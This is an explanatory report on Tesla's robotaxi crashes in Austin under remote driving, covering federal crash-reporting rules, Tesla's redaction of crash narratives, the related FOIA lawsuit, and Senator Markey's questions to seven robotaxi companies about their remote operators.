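# Tesla robotaxi crashes under remote control: the federal crash reports unredacted in May 2026

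## Robotaxis, remote operators and federal crash reports

In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published Tesla's descriptions of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis, the self-driving taxis it first launched in Austin, Texas. Tesla had withheld the descriptions from the public for most of a year as confidential business information. In two of them, Tesla disclosed that a remote operator was driving the car when it crashed. One car hit a metal fence in July 2025 and the other hit a construction barricade in January 2026, both at under 10 mph. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarized all 17 crashes, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* relayed TechCrunch's account of the two remote cases.

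Remote help is common among robotaxi companies. Other companies also have staff who monitor cars from a distance, but Engadget notes that they typically advise the driving software and let it do the driving. Understanding the Tesla reports therefore requires a few definitions and some knowledge of what a federal crash report contains.

### Automation levels and the stranded car

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a car in place of a human. It performs what engineers call the dynamic driving task, which covers the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it.

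Most of this vocabulary comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human has to stay fully engaged in driving. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under some conditions, but a human has to be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited domain of places and conditions, and the people aboard are passengers who don't have to be ready to take over. Level 5 is the same without the limits. Levels 3 to 5 count as ADS, while Level 2 is driver assistance.

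A robotaxi business needs Level 4 more or less by definition, since a car that needs somebody ready to grab the wheel still has a driver to pay. But with nobody ready to take over, the ADS has to cope with its own failures. What it should do is reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state, whenever it cannot continue the trip. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, describe what follows. Often the ADS can set off again by itself. Sometimes it can't, and then the company has a stranded vehicle, possibly in a live lane, with no one inside whose job is to drive it. Remote operators exist largely for this moment. (Hans works for Vay, a Berlin company that sells remote driving, and the paper is fairly warm toward that product.)

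### Advising a car and driving it

A robotaxi might stop behind a delivery van parked across its lane. A remote operator sees on the camera feed that the van isn't about to move. The operator might draw a path around the van and send it to the car. The automated driving system (ADS) checks the path against what the car's sensors detect, then either follows it or rejects it, for example because a cyclist is coming the other way. Alternatively, the operator might take over the steering, brakes and accelerator, drive the car around the van, and then return control to the ADS.

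J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Section 3.23 defines remote assistance as a remote human's "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" to an ADS-equipped vehicle, so that the trip can continue when the ADS meets a situation it can't manage. Section 3.24 defines remote driving as a remote driver's "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback when the ADS can't continue. Because performing part of the task is enough, someone who only works the brake from a distance, in real time, is a remote driver.

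In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program under SAE, published a best practice meant to stop people from confusing the two. It describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle." The self-driving truck company Aurora helped write it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely, and acts on it only if it finds a safe way. The shuttle operator May Mobility similarly told the senator that its ADS has to validate whatever the remote agent proposes, and can reject, adjust or delay it.

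Whether remote driving changes a car's level is less settled. A 2021 interview about J3016 in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, considered a passing maneuver much like the one around the van. It classed a car that gets past under remote driving as Level 3 and one that gets past with remote assistance as Level 4, presumably because a system that needs a remote driver still relies on a human to take over. Other specialists describe remote driving as occasional support for Level 4 cars. The answer doesn't affect federal crash reporting, because both levels are ADS, but it might affect a company's claim to have a Level 4 service.

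*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful attempt to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. It divides the car's software into three stages. In the Sense stage, the software works out what is around the car. In the Plan stage, it chooses a maneuver, a path and a speed. In the Act stage, controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and brake movements. If the operator's input goes straight to the Act stage, the human is driving. If the car processes that input only at the Sense or Plan stage, the ADS is still driving and the human is assisting.

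The operator's equipment therefore doesn't show whether the operator is driving the car or assisting it. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped for a shadow it mistakes for an obstacle, and a remote operator who uses a steering wheel and pedals to "drive" over the shadow. If the car treats that input only as confirmation that the way is clear and then does the driving itself, the operator is assisting. A car may also propose a path on the operator's screen. An operator who then follows that path by hand is driving remotely, even though the car did some of the planning.

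In a crash report, the relevant difference between remote driving and remote assistance is who has to avoid collisions. Under remote driving it is the human, perhaps with help from software in the car that caps the speed near obstacles or blocks steering that would cause a collision. Under remote assistance it is normally the ADS. Shi and colleagues describe an important exception, in which an assistant tells the ADS that an area is clear after the ADS has detected an object there. The ADS may then disregard the object, so its collision avoidance is no longer reliable and the assistant has to keep watching. Remote assistance can therefore contribute to a crash, and saying that the ADS was in control doesn't fully explain what a remote operator did.

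Tesla wrote in its narratives of the two Austin crashes that the teleoperator (its word there for a remote operator) "took over vehicle control," which is remote driving under any of these definitions. Alvarez (2026) reproduced the narratives in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*.

### The Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, so that the agency can spot possible safety defects. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, the month Tesla's service opened.

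The duty falls on the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA lists by name, not on car owners or dealers. Tesla both builds and operates its robotaxis. The stricter ADS rules still apply when an employee supervises from inside the car, because the order's definition of an ADS applies "regardless of the presence of a safety operator" and includes prototypes.

A crash is reportable if it happened on a publicly accessible US road and the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. How soon the report is due, and whether one is due at all, depends on the outcome:

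| Outcome of the crash | ADS engaged | Level 2 driver assistance engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to a hospital for treatment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Air bag deployed | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report for this alone |
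| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company has notice of the crash, which may be later than the crash itself. Notice can come from the car's own data, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company has to report whether or not it has verified the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

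The bottom row of the table explains why robotaxi filings contain so many scrapes. A robotaxi that bumps a pole at walking pace requires a federal report if there is any damage, but the same bump in a customer's car running driver assistance does not.

A crash under remote control gets into the ADS data if the ADS was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, as when the ADS stops the car, a remote operator takes over, and the car hits something a few seconds later. NHTSA's definition of "engaged" in the order doesn't mention remote driving. So if a remote operator had been driving for a minute before the impact, a company that regarded the ADS as off for that whole minute could argue that the order didn't require a report. Nothing in the public record shows that Tesla or any other company has left out a crash on those grounds, but the count of remotely driven crashes in this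 data is still a minimum.

Each report has two parts. The first consists of many coded fields, in which the company picks from fixed options or enters a number. These fields include the month, city, road type, weather, the car's speed and movement before the crash, what it hit, and the worst injury alleged. The second part is the narrative, a free-text account of what happened before, during and after the crash. The narrative is one of three items that companies may ask NHTSA to treat as confidential.

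The crash reports have a coded field, "Driver / Operator Type," that should reveal a remote operator. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* (2025), a guide from just before the amended form came in, lists options that include a person in the vehicle, a remote person, both, and "None." "Remote" applies to anyone outside the car who is capable of remote driving, fallback or assistance, so the code doesn't distinguish between someone who steered, someone who gave advice, and someone who only could have done either.

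The coded data also depend on the company filling in the form sensibly. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Tesla's filing on the January 2026 barricade crash. Tesla chose "None," which in the older guide means that no individual was responsible for any part of the dynamic driving task. But according to the narrative in the same filing, a safety monitor was in the car and a teleoperator drove it into a barricade. Unless the new form redefined "None," the coded answer contradicts the narrative, and a reader with only the coded data would have had no reason to suspect remote driving.

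NHTSA publishes the data monthly in three files, one for crashes with an ADS engaged, one for crashes with Level 2 driver assistance engaged, and one for crashes where the company didn't report which kind of system was running. Robotaxi crashes go in the first. NHTSA warns on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it reproduces what companies submit, apart from redactions and a few identifiers it adds, and that early reports may be incomplete or unverified. It makes no finding of fault in the files.

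The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so outsiders have to find mileage elsewhere to calculate a crash rate. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by 14 crashes to get about one crash per 57,000 miles, and compared that with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the mileage is partly extrapolated and the 14 crashes include curb scrapes and cases where another driver hit a stationary Tesla, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

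The missing denominator is a bigger problem for remote operation. Because the order covers only crashes, remote sessions that end without one don't appear in the data. Companies don't report how often operators step in, how often they drive rather than advise, or how far they drive. Two crashes under remote driving could have come from fifty sessions or fifty thousand, which would be very different safety records.

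### Tesla's Austin service in June 2025

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. It used Model Y cars, the company's ordinary mid-size SUV, with the ADS driving and an employee aboard as a safety monitor to watch the ADS and intervene if necessary. According to the crash reports, when the car got stuck, the monitor requested support, and a remote operator could then take over the controls. Tesla was working this way by July 2025, when the fence crash happened. Electrek reports that a monitor was in the car for all 17 crashes in the May 2026 release, the latest of which was in March 2026.

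Accounts differ on where the monitor sat. Engadget puts the monitor "behind the wheel" in both remotely driven crashes. Tesla's narratives, as Alvarez reproduces them, describe a safety monitor as "present" but don't specify a seat. Riders' videos of the first trips in June 2025 show the monitor in the front passenger seat, with no steering wheel or pedals within easy reach. The videos are better evidence of the seating at launch, but they don't prove where the monitor sat during either crash.

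The circumstances of the July crash suggest that the monitor was in the passenger seat. The car had stopped at the side of a street and wasn't moving off, and the monitor requested remote support. That would be odd for someone sitting behind a working steering wheel, but a company rule against monitors driving would explain the request just as well.

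## June 2025 to February 2026: crash descriptions withheld from the public

Before May 2026, NHTSA's public data on the July 2025 fence crash showed that a 2026 Model Y had hit a fixed object in Austin at 8 mph with its ADS engaged, and that someone had a minor injury that didn't require a hospital. The narrative field contained only the line "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION." According to Electrek, every other robotaxi report from Tesla had the same line.

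Tesla disclosed in the withheld text that a teleoperator had been driving. The public data did not indicate this and listed the ADS as engaged, so a reader would more likely have blamed the software.

The redactions also hid details that would have helped Tesla. In February 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) relayed the coded details of five newly published crashes. In the fastest, the car hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight. According to the narrative Tesla later released, the car had punctured a tire on uneven pavement and touched a curb with the flat tire as it slowed to pull over.

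### How a company withholds a narrative

Almost everything on the federal crash form is public. NHTSA decided in advance that most of the fields contain nothing confidential, because police forces and the agency's own databases already make that kind of information widely available. A company may claim confidentiality only for the narrative, the driving system's version, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD, the places and conditions the system is designed for).

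To withhold a narrative, the company ticks a box marked "CBI," for confidential business information, and types brackets around the words it wants to withhold. The online form removes those words from the public version. Ticking the box without adding brackets isn't a valid claim. The company must also email NHTSA's Office of the Chief Counsel a letter supporting the claim, a certificate, and both a complete and a redacted copy of the report. One request can cover a batch of reports.

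Companies have to insert the brackets by hand because NHTSA wants them to identify exactly what is confidential. It instructs them to make claims "narrowly tailored to the specific information protectable by the applicable standards." Tesla withheld the whole fence narrative, though it could have bracketed only a software detail, if there was one, and left the teleoperator and the fence visible.

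NHTSA decides these requests under 49 CFR Part 512, its regulation on confidential business information, and may deny them. But the form removes the bracketed words as soon as the company marks them, before anyone at NHTSA has considered the company's argument. The phrase "may contain" in the public data could equally describe a claim that NHTSA hasn't yet decided or one it has accepted.

Anyone who wants the missing text can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if NHTSA refuses. In court, NHTSA has to justify withholding the text, and a federal judge decides whether it must be released.

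### The legal test for confidential information

FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from outside the government. For decades, courts commonly treated such information as confidential only if releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, holding that information is confidential at least when it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the owner provided it under an assurance of privacy.

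In the Standing General Order, NHTSA cited *Argus Leader* and told companies that it was giving no assurance of confidentiality for the crash-report fields it considers public. It left open whether narratives had such an assurance. In a December 2025 letter about a different submission to NHTSA, Tesla quoted the *Argus Leader* test and argued that the agency had "a long history of categorically treating this kind of information as confidential."

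Since Congress amended FOIA in 2016, an agency generally has to foresee harm from releasing information before it can use an exemption, so companies still argue that disclosure would hurt them. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which accompanied data on eight reported crashes, is typical. Tesla told NHTSA's chief counsel that release would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing what its software can do, what data its vehicles capture and transmit, and how it investigates incidents.

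### Tesla's argument and the *Washington Post* lawsuit

Tesla argued for secrecy most fully in a lawsuit about driver assistance in its customers' cars. The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA under FOIA in May 2024, according to docket entries on Law360, and Tesla joined the case to defend the redactions. In a filing in June 2025, the month its robotaxi service opened, Tesla told the court that it "would suffer financial and economic harm if the requested information is disclosed."

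Electrek's *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’ if its self-driving crash data* reports Tesla's argument that if the public data included hardware and software versions, competitors could count the crashes for each version, judge how well each one worked, and "draw conclusions as to Tesla's rate of progress." Eddie Gates, Tesla's director for field reliability engineering, added in a declaration that competitors could learn how Tesla identifies and examines crashes, what data it gathers from them, and where its features are weak, then use that knowledge to improve their own systems.

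Tesla also claimed that it would suffer "disparagement harm." In its motion, quoted at length in Hurd's *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (2025), the company warned that competitors might draw "speculative conclusions" from preliminary crash information and use them to promote their own technology at Tesla's expense. Hurd interprets this more bluntly to mean that the data might put people off buying Teslas. NHTSA sided with Tesla.

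The argument about software versions is the most persuasive of these, but it has little to do with the crash narratives. A list of crashes by version might help a competitor follow Tesla's progress, although the competitor would also need the miles driven on each version. An account of a person driving a car into a fence reveals much less about the software. Gates's concern about investigative methods could justify redacting passages that describe them, but the robotaxi narratives Tesla later released mostly describe where the vehicles were and how they collided.

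The *Post*'s lawyers replied that software and hardware versions weren't secret, because drivers could look them up in their own cars.

The court ruled on March 25, 2026. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarizes the decision, which gave Tesla and NHTSA much of what they wanted:

| Information the *Post* requested | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA could withhold them |
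| Tesla's crash narratives | NHTSA could withhold them |
| Whether Tesla's cars were within their ODD | Unresolved, because NHTSA hadn't shown that release would cause harm |
| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA hadn't justified withholding it |
| Exact crash locations | Unresolved, because the court needed more information about privacy |

*Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) also reports that the court found Tesla's narratives confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm.

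Tesla did better than the other manufacturers because it gave the court evidence of how it handled the information. NHTSA's declaration had gaps, which Tesla's submission filled for its versions and narratives. The court held that a company's request for confidentiality wasn't enough by itself, even if NHTSA had granted it. The court also rejected the *Post*'s argument about drivers, reasoning that seeing one car's data is different from having the combined data for all of them.

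NHTSA's past decisions also helped Tesla. The court found that the agency had "routinely" granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, with few exceptions, and that Tesla had reasonably relied on this. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the court used NHTSA's past grants of confidentiality as a reason to find the information confidential.

The ruling concerned driver-assistance crashes, so it didn't settle whether Tesla could withhold its robotaxi narratives, though much of the reasoning might have applied to them too. Tesla published the robotaxi narratives in May 2026 without a court forcing it to, less than two months after winning the right to keep similar text secret.

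### What other robotaxi companies publish and withhold

The court considered how Tesla customarily treated its own information, so other companies' greater openness didn't matter. Electrek says operators including Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility gave detailed accounts of their crashes, and that Tesla was the only ADS operator to redact every narrative in full.

Two of those companies confirmed their practice to Senator Edward Markey, who on February 3, 2026, sent robotaxi and self-driving truck companies questions about their remote operators. His office published the replies, including Interiano's for Aurora. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, told him that it doesn't redact its narratives or seek confidentiality for them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told him that it doesn't request confidentiality for its narratives either, and that they would therefore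 include any role its remote staff had played in a reportable crash.

The same companies were much less open about how often their cars need help. Markey had asked how often remote sessions occur and in what share of them a human's input changes the car's driving plan. Waymo replied that it has detailed figures on requests for help, broken down by city and time of day, but that publishing them would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress." Tesla had made a similar argument in court about its rate of progress.

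Waymo also argued that the number of requests isn't very informative, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before a remote agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the number alone. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the plan, which would have addressed much of that objection, and Waymo withheld that figure too.

May Mobility refused to give its rate of remote sessions, saying that the rate was confidential and that companies don't measure it in a standard way. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies." Zoox, Nuro and Tesla gave no figure. Motional, another robotaxi company, disclosed that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but didn't say how many interactions there were.

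Waymo also declined to describe any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance had played a part, and it treated its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. But it said in the same letter that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That works out to roughly 43 or more vehicles per agent if the whole fleet were on the road at once.

Waymo and Zoox aren't fully transparent about remote operation either, but readers can check the narratives in their crash reports for any mention of a remote operator. Readers couldn't do this with Tesla's reports because the narratives were withheld.

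### Fourteen redacted reports by February 2026

By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The table reconstructs how the total grew, using the months Electrek later listed and the five crashes Grzelewski described as new. It groups crashes by when they happened, which was before the public could see them.

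| Month of crash | Crashes | Running total | What the Tesla collided with |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 | 3 | A fixed object and two SUVs |
| September 2025 | 4 | 7 | A dog, a car, a fixed object and a pedicab |
| October 2025 | 1 | 8 | A trailer hitch |
| November 2025 | 1 | 9 | A motor scooter |
| December 2025 | 1 | 10 | A fixed object |
| January 2026 | 4 | 14 | A pole, a fixed object, a heavy truck and a bus |

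Readers could infer some of what had happened from the speeds and movements in the coded data. The Tesla was stationary in the January collision with the bus, for example, so the bus had probably hit it. Crashes in which the Tesla was moving were harder to interpret. The fence crash, at 8 mph, and a September collision with a metal chain, at 6 mph, both looked like a Tesla hitting a fixed object, but a remote operator was driving in the first and the ADS in the second.

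The 14 crashes didn't yet include the January 2026 barricade crash, the second with a remote operator driving. None of the five new crashes Grzelewski listed matches its speed of 9 mph. Tesla's report presumably arrived too late for that month's data. The crash later brought the January count to five and the total to 15.

When Markey asked Tesla on February 3 whether its operators ever drove cars remotely, the fence crash was the only example among the reports in the table, and no one could have identified it from the public data.

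## February and March 2026: what Tesla told the Senate about remote driving

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent much the same letter to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In his letter to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, Markey (2026) wrote that remote operators "do not directly control the steering, braking, or acceleration of the vehicle." He was wrong about Tesla, as the two Austin crashes had shown, but the redactions kept him from knowing it. He did suspect that the difference between operating a car and giving its software specific directives "can be difficult to discern" in practice.

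Markey asked 14 questions, 11 of them parts of question 1. He asked what remote operators may do (1a), whether they ever drive the car (1b) and how often cars get remote help (1c). Other parts covered where operators work, communication delays (1f), licenses, sobriety, cybersecurity and record-keeping. In question 2, he asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote help played a part, "whether through advice, instruction, or operator override." Question 3 was about training and fatigue. In question 4, he asked for copies of internal policies, including speed limits on remote intervention and plans for a failed connection.

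Markey asked about frequency partly because of a discrepancy at Waymo that he called unexplained. In 2021, Reuters reported that a former Waymo remote operator claimed he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different things, but nobody outside Waymo can check without data on remote sessions.

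### What Tesla said before it replied

The day after Markey sent his letters, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, disclosed under Markey's questioning that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026).

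Tesla sent Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, to testify before the Senate. In his written statement, *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), he wrote that Tesla's robotaxi software "performs the entire dynamic driving task" and doesn't need an attentive human driver. He didn't mention remote operators in the statement. When a senator asked at the hearing how Tesla protects its cars from hackers, Moravy replied that the controls for going, stopping and steering are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle," according to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026).

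Moravy's statement is hard to reconcile with remote driving. He was answering a question about attackers, so he may have meant only that outsiders can't get in. The statement might also be true in a narrow technical sense, if an operator's commands go to the ADS, which then works the controls. But a senator could reasonably have concluded that nobody outside a Tesla could drive it.

Moravy also said that no one had ever taken control of a Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress 'no one has ever' taken control* disputes this with the case of Jason Hughes, a security researcher. In 2017, from his home in North Carolina, Hughes moved a Tesla in California by activating Summon, a feature that moves the car without anyone in it. Tesla fixed the flaw and paid him $50,000.

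On February 13, Tesla (2026) described a more important role for remote operators in comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. It argued that basing them in the United States helps "ensure reliability for safety-critical interventions," and said their work is sometimes time-sensitive. Tesla also used the comments to criticize Waymo's reliability and promote its own American staff, so it had a reason to stress the job's importance.

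### How Tesla's operators help a car

Tesla was the last of the seven companies to answer Markey. In the company's March 26 letter, public policy director Karen Steakley wrote that Tesla had designed its ADS to drive safely without remote assistance in common and uncommon situations. Operators get involved only when the ADS or a rider requests help.

If a rider asks, the operator can talk to them over two-way audio. If the ADS asks, the operator becomes responsible for "ensuring safe trip progression" and may advise the car or change its path. The operator can also send it specific commands:

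- nudge the car forward or backward, at low speed and over a short distance
- lock or unlock the doors
- reboot the car's systems
- change the destination or a waypoint, which is an intermediate point on the route

Most of these leave the driving to the ADS. A new waypoint might route the car around a closed street, but the ADS would still control its speed and steering. A nudge is harder to classify because the operator is directly asking the car to move.

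Steakley didn't list requests from safety monitors, although a monitor had requested remote help before the July fence crash. She didn't mention the monitors at all, and she described the Austin service as "fully autonomous."

### The conditions for remote driving

Steakley told Markey that Tesla's cars "are not remotely driven under normal operations." In rare cases, she wrote, an operator may temporarily take direct control, but only after trying every other available intervention.

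The operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less. If the ADS grants access, the operator can drive at up to 10 mph. Steakley said in her answer about cybersecurity that Tesla's system also limits acceleration, and that it checks the quality of the connection and the health of the car's systems before accepting any commands. It may also disable some functions depending on the car's situation.

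In that second answer, she wrote that direct input can start "only from a stationary position," which is stricter than a limit of 2 mph. She didn't explain the difference, which may be a tolerance for a car that is still rolling slowly. Under either version, an operator can use remote driving to recover a car that has stopped or nearly stopped, but can't take over at normal traffic speed to avert a crash.

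Tesla says it has this capability so that it can promptly move a car that "may be in a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field representative. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the February hearing that first responders do sometimes have to move stuck self-driving vehicles themselves. Tesla's argument is strongest for a car with nobody aboard, but a Tesla employee was in the car in both of the Austin crashes.

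The 10 mph limit makes a serious collision less likely, but cars can still crash below it, as they did in Austin at 8 and 9 mph. Steakley didn't say when Tesla introduced the limit, and it may not have applied in July 2025.

She also didn't say whether the car would brake for an obstacle while a remote operator was driving it. Such braking may matter more than the speed limit, because without it the main protection against a collision is an operator watching delayed camera images. She didn't explain what the car does if the connection deteriorates after the operator has started driving. She introduced her conditions with "such as," so Tesla may have other safeguards she didn't mention.

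### The operators and their training

All of Tesla's remote operators are its own employees, working in Austin and in Palo Alto, California. The Palo Alto staff back up the Austin service. Markey had asked how many operators worked at each center, but Steakley didn't tell him.

Tesla's remote operators must have held a US driver's license for at least three years and must keep a clean driving record. They must also pass criminal background checks and a drug test, followed by random testing. Aurora asks for at least five years of driving history and Waymo for five years with a clean record, even though neither lets its remote staff drive. Tesla asks for less driving experience for the harder job, though that doesn't show that its operators are worse drivers.

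Tesla trains operators in the classroom and behind the wheel, and prefers applicants who have worked in ride-hailing or other driving jobs. Trainees practice on simulations of real cases, and a team lead has to approve them before they help cars in service. Steakley didn't say how long training takes, how much of it is spent practicing remote driving, or what equipment operators use to drive, such as whether they have a steering wheel and pedals. Staff at Motional and May Mobility can't drive the cars remotely. Motional's training takes about 60 days, and May Mobility's trainees work with live vehicles on closed roads before they move to public ones.

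Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests, and internal software assigns operators to cars. They can't connect to a car whenever they like. A shift typically includes 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, and operators may work at most five days in a row. Tesla's software checks them for signs of inattention.

Tesla logs every remote action, audits a selection of sessions each week, and examines the remote data when it investigates a crash. It should therefore have been able to count how often its operators drove cars and identify the crashes in which they were driving.

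### The questions Tesla didn't answer

Steakley reprinted the questions she answered but skipped 1(c), 1(f), 2 and 4. At the end of the letter, she wrote that answering parts of Markey's other inquiries "would necessarily reveal highly sensitive trade secrets." She offered to discuss other ways of addressing his concerns.

**How often operators help (1c).** Steakley had told Markey that remote driving was for "rare cases," which could mean once a month or once a day to a company whose cars make thousands of trips. He couldn't judge what she meant without a number, although Tesla could argue, as Waymo did, that giving one would reveal its engineering progress.

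**Communication delays (1f).** Tesla gave no latency figures, although delay is most dangerous when a human is driving remotely. Aurora gave none either, but its staff only advise its trucks.

Tesla's explanation does least to justify leaving out the crashes that involved remote help. The fence and barricade crashes had both happened by the time Steakley wrote. Markey had asked for the date, location, damage and injuries, and for any lessons learned. Describing the lessons might have exposed something proprietary, but Tesla could have disclosed that the crashes had happened without revealing how its software works. It published descriptions of both two months later.

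Tesla could not easily have argued that a question about "remote assistance" didn't cover remote driving, because Markey included "operator override" and Steakley herself used the term "remote assistance operators" for the people who drive.

**Internal policies (4).** Tesla didn't provide copies of its policies, but it had already described some of the limits Markey asked about, including the speed cap. It was more open about those limits than Waymo, which refused to disclose "specific system boundaries." Tesla still hadn't described its plan for a failed connection.

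Markey learned from the letter that Tesla's operators could drive its cars remotely, which Moravy had not told the committee, but he did not learn that operators had crashed while doing so.

### Six companies whose staff don't drive

The other six companies said their remote staff don't drive their vehicles. The table compares what each company lets its staff do and how it responded when Markey asked about crashes and near misses.

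| Company | What remote staff may do | Response about crashes involving remote help |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, send commands, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | No answer |
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths, with an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | Declined as confidential |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | Pointed to its public crash reports |
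| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's proposals | Declined as confidential, but pointed to federal crash data |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop | None had occurred |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No specific answer |
| Aurora | Give its trucks information or advice | Repeated that staff don't drive |

Of the seven companies, only Motional said plainly that remote help had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Tesla's silence on that question was therefore not unusual, but Tesla was the only one that permitted remote driving.

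Aurora and May Mobility presented the restriction as part of the vehicle's design. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks don't allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an intruder can drive one from a distance. May Mobility wrote that its staff have "zero direct access" to the driving controls.

These are mostly the companies' own accounts. Waymo also had an outside audit in 2025 by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's remote assistance centers. According to Waymo, the auditors considered whether its staff were giving remote assistance or driving remotely, and confirmed that its practices followed industry guidance on remote assistance.

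Waymo also contrasted itself with "other U.S. and Chinese companies" that use remote driving, and linked to a June 2025 Reuters article about how Tesla was expected to control its robotaxis remotely. The industry therefore knew about Tesla's plans for remote driving, though not about its crashes under remote control.

Motional doesn't allow remote driving, so when its staff can't resolve a problem from a distance, the car stays where it is in a minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it. Tesla wants to avoid that wait. Which approach is safer depends on how often cars get stuck in dangerous places and how often remote drivers hit things, and neither company has published the numbers needed to compare them.

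### Waymo's 2 mph tool and the limits of advice

Waymo's exception slightly blurs the line between advising a car and driving it. The company built a tool for cars stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent in the United States could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, using fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

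Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, but the classification depends on how the car handles the agent's prompt. If the ADS treats the prompt as a request, checks the way ahead and stops for an obstacle, the agent is assisting. If the chosen angle and speed go straight to the car's controllers, the agent would be a remote driver under Shi and colleagues' test, even at low speed. Waymo said in general that its ADS can reject suggestions, but it didn't explain how that works with this tool.

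Tesla's forward and reverse nudge raises the same question. Tesla listed it among the commands that don't amount to remote driving, but didn't say whether the ADS checks for obstacles during the movement. The public evidence isn't enough for an engineer to say confidently whether either tool counts as remote driving.

Tesla's last resort clearly counts as remote driving, and it allows much more than Waymo's tool does. Waymo's agent can move a car a short distance at 2 mph, while Tesla's operator can drive at 10 mph, which gives the same car 25 times as much kinetic energy.

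A company can also depend heavily on remote staff who never drive the cars. During a San Francisco power outage on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to cross intersections. According to Tesla's comments to the California commission, Waymo conceded that it received more requests than its staff could handle, which led to long delays and stopped cars. Tesla said its own ride-hailing cars in the area completed every trip that day, but those cars had human drivers using driver assistance, so their record doesn't show how Tesla's robotaxis would have performed.

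Advice can also be dangerous if the car acts on it when it shouldn't. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

### Markey's report

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published the results on March 31, 2026, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report's main finding was that every company had refused to disclose how often its remote staff intervene.

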